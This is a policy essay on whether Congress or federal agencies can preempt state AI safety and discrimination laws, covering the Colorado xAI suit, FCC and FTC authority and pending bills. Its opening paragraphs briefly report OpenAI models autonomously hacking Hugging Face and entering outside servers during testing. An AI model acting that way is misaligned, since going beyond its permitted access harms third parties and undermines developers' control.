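Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that members of Congress from both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems. They cited an "inadvertent and autonomous" hack of the AI startup Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI may still defeat those allegations.

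The break-ins make it hard to argue that the risk states are guarding against is imaginary. But they were not mass-casualty events, and they do not show that a transparency law would have prevented them. Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that procedural duties make anyone safer. SB 53 might not even have required a report, because a model that enters a stranger's server during a test, injures nobody and hides nothing from its developer probably fits none of the four parts of the definition of a "critical safety incident". California seems to have noticed the gap. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Newsom issued an order in September asking state agencies for new safety plans, which Mills expects to extend incident reporting to "loss-of-control incidents" such as these hacks.

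So the incidents strengthen the state's interest in safety more than the case for SB 53's particular duties. That may be enough to justify a law that costs so little to comply with, but a rule on training would need better evidence that it reduces the danger.

### The Colorado suit

The most direct test so far concerns Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, not a frontier safety law. The Colorado law required developers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on April 9, 2026, alleging violations of free speech, due process and equal protection. It also brought separate Commerce Clause claims based on extraterritoriality and Pike balancing.

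The extraterritoriality claim is the better of the two. The law defined a consumer as any Colorado resident, wherever that person was. xAI argued that if a Coloradan visited a clinic in another state and the clinic used Grok in a medical decision, xAI could be liable in Colorado, although it built the model in California and no part of the decision took place in Colorado. It cited *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), in which a federal appeals court rejected a Minnesota law that covered precious-metal sales to Minnesotans anywhere in the world. xAI weakened its position by acknowledging that Grok has many registered users in Colorado, since the footnote in *Ross* concerned people with no connection to the state. Colorado could also fix much of the problem by limiting the law to decisions made in Colorado.

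On Pike balancing, xAI said it would have to alter Grok nationwide and perhaps retrain it. It called the law's benefits speculative because the legislature had made no findings and other laws already prohibit discrimination. It also cited *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999), an internet case in which the federal appeals court covering Colorado called for "a cohesive national scheme of regulation". That precedent helps xAI more than *Pataki* would, though it too predates *Ross* and modern ways of locating users.

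The Justice Department joined the suit that month. The president's December 2025 order had told the department's new AI task force to use the Commerce Clause argument against state laws, but the department's announcement accused Colorado of violating equal protection. *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, from the law firm McDermott, adds compelled speech and an "unduly burdensome" compliance framework to the department's complaints, and does not mention the Commerce Clause either.

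No court has ruled on xAI's commerce claims. A magistrate judge paused enforcement on April 27 at the parties' request. Under Chung's *Minute Order* (2026), Colorado may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The pause also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, and Colorado soon passed one. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the replacement to May 14 and gives its compliance deadline as January 1, 2027. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law removes many of the disputed provisions and may make some or all of the claims moot. The pause was still in force in early October,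 when Mills described the state's plans for a hearing on its proposed rules.

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* describes the closest case, xAI's challenge to another California law, on training data transparency. In July 2026 xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, this time on free speech grounds alone, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The court refused an injunction, largely because xAI had waited three months after the law passed to sue. A developer trying to block New York's RAISE Act before it takes effect could face the same objection, since the governor signed the final amendments in March.

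## Why Szóka wants Congress, and not an agency, to override the states

No court has yet struck down a state AI safety law under the Commerce Clause, so opponents of those laws need federal law to displace them. In July 2025 the White House looked for a way to do this without waiting for Congress, asking the FCC in its AI Action Plan to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act of 1934. The October 2025 filing was a response to that request and contains the most detailed legal argument about preempting state AI laws that Szóka has signed.

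### Why the FCC lacks the power

Dunstan and colleagues start from *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only when acting within power Congress has delegated to it. In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress put the FCC in charge of "communication by wire and radio". The act mentions security and national defense in only a few places, such as a provision on devices that interfere with radio reception.

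They then argue that AI is not a communications service. Congress's 2020 definition of AI describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and it does not mention a network. They say the FCC can't regulate AI just because many AI systems send their answers over a network, any more than the Department of Transportation can regulate farming because produce moves by highway.

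The FCC sometimes claims ancillary authority, which lets it go beyond its express powers where that serves a duty Congress gave it. Two rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington limit this authority. In 2005 the court struck down the "broadcast flag" rule, which required digital televisions to recognize a code restricting the redistribution of programs. The rule governed what devices did after receiving a broadcast, and the court found it "ancillary to nothing" in the statute. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the agency cited general statements of policy by Congress to justify its attempt to stop Comcast from interfering with customers' file-sharing. Judge David Tatel wrote that accepting that argument would virtually free the FCC from its "congressional tether". By the same reasoning, a national policy of leading the world in AI would not let the FCC override a state AI law.

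The large amount of data AI companies send over the network doesn't strengthen the case for FCC regulation either. Netflix accounts for as much as 15% of worldwide internet traffic, by the filing's figure, and the FCC has never regulated it. The agency calls such companies "edge providers", meaning that they supply content or applications over the internet without running the network. Dunstan and colleagues say the FCC has long held that it has no authority over edge providers, but in the 2015 order they quote, the agency said only that it had "no intent" to regulate them, which leaves open whether it could. The Netflix comparison therefore shows that regulating AI would break with FCC practice, but the court rulings are stronger evidence that it would be unlawful.

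### Carr's reading of Section 253

FCC chairman Brendan Carr thinks the agency may already have express power to preempt some state AI laws. According to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*, Carr said states may be regulating some AI services too heavily and that the FCC might help streamline the rules. He cited Section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state and local rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company from providing a telecommunications service, and Section 332, which covers mobile services.

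Dunstan and colleagues reply that Section 253 requires a serious obstacle, and quote a 2004 appeals court ruling that "not every increase in costs creates a prohibition". Their main objection is that AI is not telecommunications, which the act defines as transmitting information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". They stress that an AI system could run entirely inside a data center and transmit nothing outside it. But most people use AI over the internet. The words "without change" support their objection better, because a chatbot that turns a one-line question into an essay has plainly changed the content.

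A stronger version of Carr's argument does not require AI to be telecommunications. Suppose a phone company uses AI to route calls around congestion, and a state requires a person to review every automated decision. The company could not run its network that way, so the FCC might say the state had effectively prohibited a telecommunications service. PYMNTS reports that industry filers urged the FCC to read Section 253 as allowing broad preemption of state AI rules that could interfere with such services. But because a state law must be a serious obstacle, the FCC could preempt only laws that actually hamper a network. California's SB 53 and the Illinois audit requirement do not stop anyone from carrying calls.

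Many people who want to keep state AI laws agree with TechFreedom about the FCC. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, wrote that the question "isn't even a close call". His reasoning depends partly on broadband not being a telecommunications service, which courts and the FCC have disputed for years. Dunstan and colleagues say AI would fall outside the definition however that dispute ended, so their argument depends less on broadband law.

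In December 2025, 23 attorneys general also urged the FCC not to preempt state AI laws. Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* lists Tennessee and Utah among them, as well as California and Illinois. They pointed to state laws on issues such as rents set by AI and consumer scams. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* quotes their view that none of these is "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks". TechFreedom's agreement is more telling than the attorneys general's own position, because they have an interest in protecting state power, while TechFreedom wants many of the same laws gone.

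The FCC asked about state AI laws in September 2025, in an inquiry into barriers to building wired networks. On December 17, Carr said the agency would open a proceeding on AI and was "open-minded on where that goes", as FedScoop reported. The president had told the FCC to open one within 90 days of a Commerce Department review of state laws. Commerce had not published that review when Jung wrote in June 2026 that the delay had left the FCC "in limbo". The FCC does not appear to have taken a further formal step.

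### What the December 2025 executive order can do

The president's order of December 11, 2025 cannot repeal a state law. A president can use an executive order to direct how federal agencies use their existing powers, but only Congress can give them new ones. The Justice Department already had the power to go to court, so it was able to create a task force in January to sue states. But Jung points out that lawsuits challenge one law at a time and that the government must prove each law invalid.

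The order would also attach conditions to an estimated $21 billion left over from a federal broadband program (Mintz, 2026). States would get a share only if they did not enact conflicting AI laws, or agreed not to enforce them during the grant period. This would put pressure on states without preempting their laws, since a state could keep its law and lose the money. In June, Commerce had still not published the notice setting out these terms.

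The order's boldest legal theory is that the federal ban on deceptive business practices can preempt state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order told the FTC to explain when it does. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, replied that the ban, in Section 5 of the FTC Act, doesn't mention preemption and doesn't occupy the field, since every state has its own consumer protection laws. That leaves conflict preemption, which would need a state law that made companies deceive people, and Jung wrote that no such law was in effect.

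The order's only example was Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Suppose a hiring model learns from past decisions that favored men, and the state makes the developer correct it. The administration could call the corrected rankings less truthful, while Colorado could answer that the past decisions had distorted the original ones. Jung thinks the FTC could preempt a state law only by first making a formal rule that addressed a clear conflict, which could easily take several years. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says it usually takes about seven.

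Szóka's objection to preemption by agency extends beyond the FCC, and he has made it under his own name. In March 2026, he and Jung told the FTC's two remaining commissioners in TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026) that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". They said that under the order, states are simply expected to accept the FTC's statement and stop enforcing their laws. They asked the agency to take public comment first, and cited a 1999 executive order that requires agencies to consult states before preempting their laws. The privacy group EPIC also holds that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

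The FTC published a draft on July 1, 2026 and asked for comments. Arnold & Porter (2026) explain that the agency would pursue companies that steer their models toward undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, and away from what users ask for or reasonably expect. The draft contains little about preemption. Tech Policy Press found that it "does not meaningfully argue" that federal law implicitly displaces state AI laws. The International Center for Law & Economics, where Stout works, told the FTC it knew of no relevant state AI law that makes it impossible to also obey the FTC Act.

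The attempt to override the states had become a proposal for federal regulation of what AI systems say. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) opposed it on free speech grounds in *Comments of TechFreedom*. They compared AI services to encyclopedias, which have long promised accuracy and impartiality, and to Fox News. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to act against the network's slogan, "Fair and Balanced," because he could not judge it without evaluating the news itself. TechFreedom's senior competition counsel, Bilal Sayyed, disagreed with them about the proposal's goal. According to TechFreedom's announcement, he filed separate comments calling it sound but the legal reasoning faulty.

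### What Szóka would have federal agencies do

Szóka does want the FTC to issue guidance on AI, but of a more traditional kind. The October filing proposes separate public workshops on unfair and on deceptive AI practices, followed by a draft policy statement for comment. It also proposes reviving "closing letters", in which the agency explains why it decided not to sue.

The two legal standards are broad. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. The AI cases on deception are clearer. The FTC accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its AI scanners would detect all weapons, and DoNotPay of falsely claiming that its "robot lawyer" worked like a human one. Companies have less guidance on unfairness, since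 even when the FTC presented its action over Rite Aid's facial recognition system as an AI case, the resulting order did not mention AI.

In their March letter, Szóka and Jung counted 13 FTC consumer protection cases involving AI and found no sign that any had led to a decision on the merits. The proposed policy statement therefore could not summarize settled law, as the FTC's 1983 statement on deception did. It could usefully tell companies what the agency believes, but a court might disagree. The October filing itself calls guidance a second-best alternative to judicial decisions.

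Dunstan and colleagues endorse Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025 as a workable model for a regulatory sandbox. A company could ask to have a federal rule waived or modified while it tested an AI product. It would have to explain why the benefits outweighed the risks, including the risk of deceiving consumers, and later report how many people used the product and what it was doing about the risks. The White House science office would report to Congress each year on the benefits, the harms and the rules waived.

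The bill offers waivers only from federal rules. A startup in the sandbox would still have to obey Colorado's law on hiring tools, so the program would not reduce the patchwork of state laws. It would also do little for a frontier developer, because few federal rules restrict how a company trains a model. The sandbox may be a good way to learn which federal rules are outdated, but it does not strengthen the case for preemption.

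### Congress after the 99–1 vote

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike the ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed to get it into the annual defense bill. In January 2026, a coalition wrote to Congress asking it to try again; TechFreedom did not sign the letter. In March, the White House published a framework urging Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft the same month that would displace state laws conflicting with its provisions. Jung wrote that the administration had shifted its focus to Congress, "where it should be".

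The most serious attempt at compromise came on June 4 with the Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Jung explains that it would displace state rules aimed specifically at how companies develop AI models for three years. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone and those on how companies deploy, sell or use AI.

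This draft would clearly preempt a state ban on training models with virology papers, but not a rule that chatbots must identify themselves. SB 53 is harder to place because its safety frameworks cover how a company assesses a model before release, which sounds like development, but some of the incidents it requires companies to report happen after deployment. Laws on discrimination by hiring tools would mostly survive, although the patchwork argument is probably strongest for them. The draft addresses the complaint that one state can change a model for the whole country much better than the complaint that small firms face many different rules.

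Jung called the draft a real concession on scope and timing but doubted it would be enough. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy had said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Anthropic wanted any preemption "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in favor of the states, though it might have been expected to welcome a single standard. Jung concluded that Congress was gridlocked and that "a regulatory patchwork seems inevitable".

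Events since June mostly support him. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. The bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

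By December 4 the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious frontier AI bills: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, which the paper calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Under the MONITOR Act, a developer might need federal approval to release a model and still owe Illinois a yearly audit. Szóka asked Congress for nearly the opposite, with fewer state duties and no new body of law for ordinary consumer protection problems.

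### Objections to an override by Congress

If Congress removed state safety laws without replacing them, the general laws that Frazier and Thierer rely on would fill only part of the gap. The FTC could probably sue a developer that falsely claimed to have tested a model for help with biological weapons, much as it took action against Evolv. But a company that makes no claim about testing has deceived nobody, and Section 5 imposes no general duty to test. In their July comments, Szóka and his colleagues also argue that most AI output is non-commercial speech outside the FTC's reach, which would limit federal enforcement further. A three-year limit like the one in the June draft would only reduce how long the gap lasts.

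If Congress preempted every state law that imposes an "undue burden", companies and states would have to litigate what that means, one law at a time. Judges would weigh burdens against benefits, much as they do in Pike balancing. They would have to do the same with Szóka's terms, "intrusive" and "burdensome". Congress could instead list the duties it wants to displace, such as training restrictions or outside audits. This would leave less to litigate, though states could try to write new laws around the list.

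Some libertarians fear federal power more than state power. A company can stop selling in one state more easily than it can leave the United States, and there are no competing state rules to compare a bad federal rule with. Szóka could answer that preemption need not create a federal regulator. The Internet Tax Freedom Act did not create one, and the 2025 moratorium would not have either. But the Senate rejected that approach almost unanimously, and the later compromises paired preemption with federal rules. If Congress will still override the states only by adding federal rules, someone with Szóka's distrust of top-down regulation would have to decide whether a single federal AI regulator is better than several states with narrower laws. His fight with the FTC over "ideological bias" suggests how hard that choice could be, because a federal agency's mistake about what AI systems may say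 affects the whole country.
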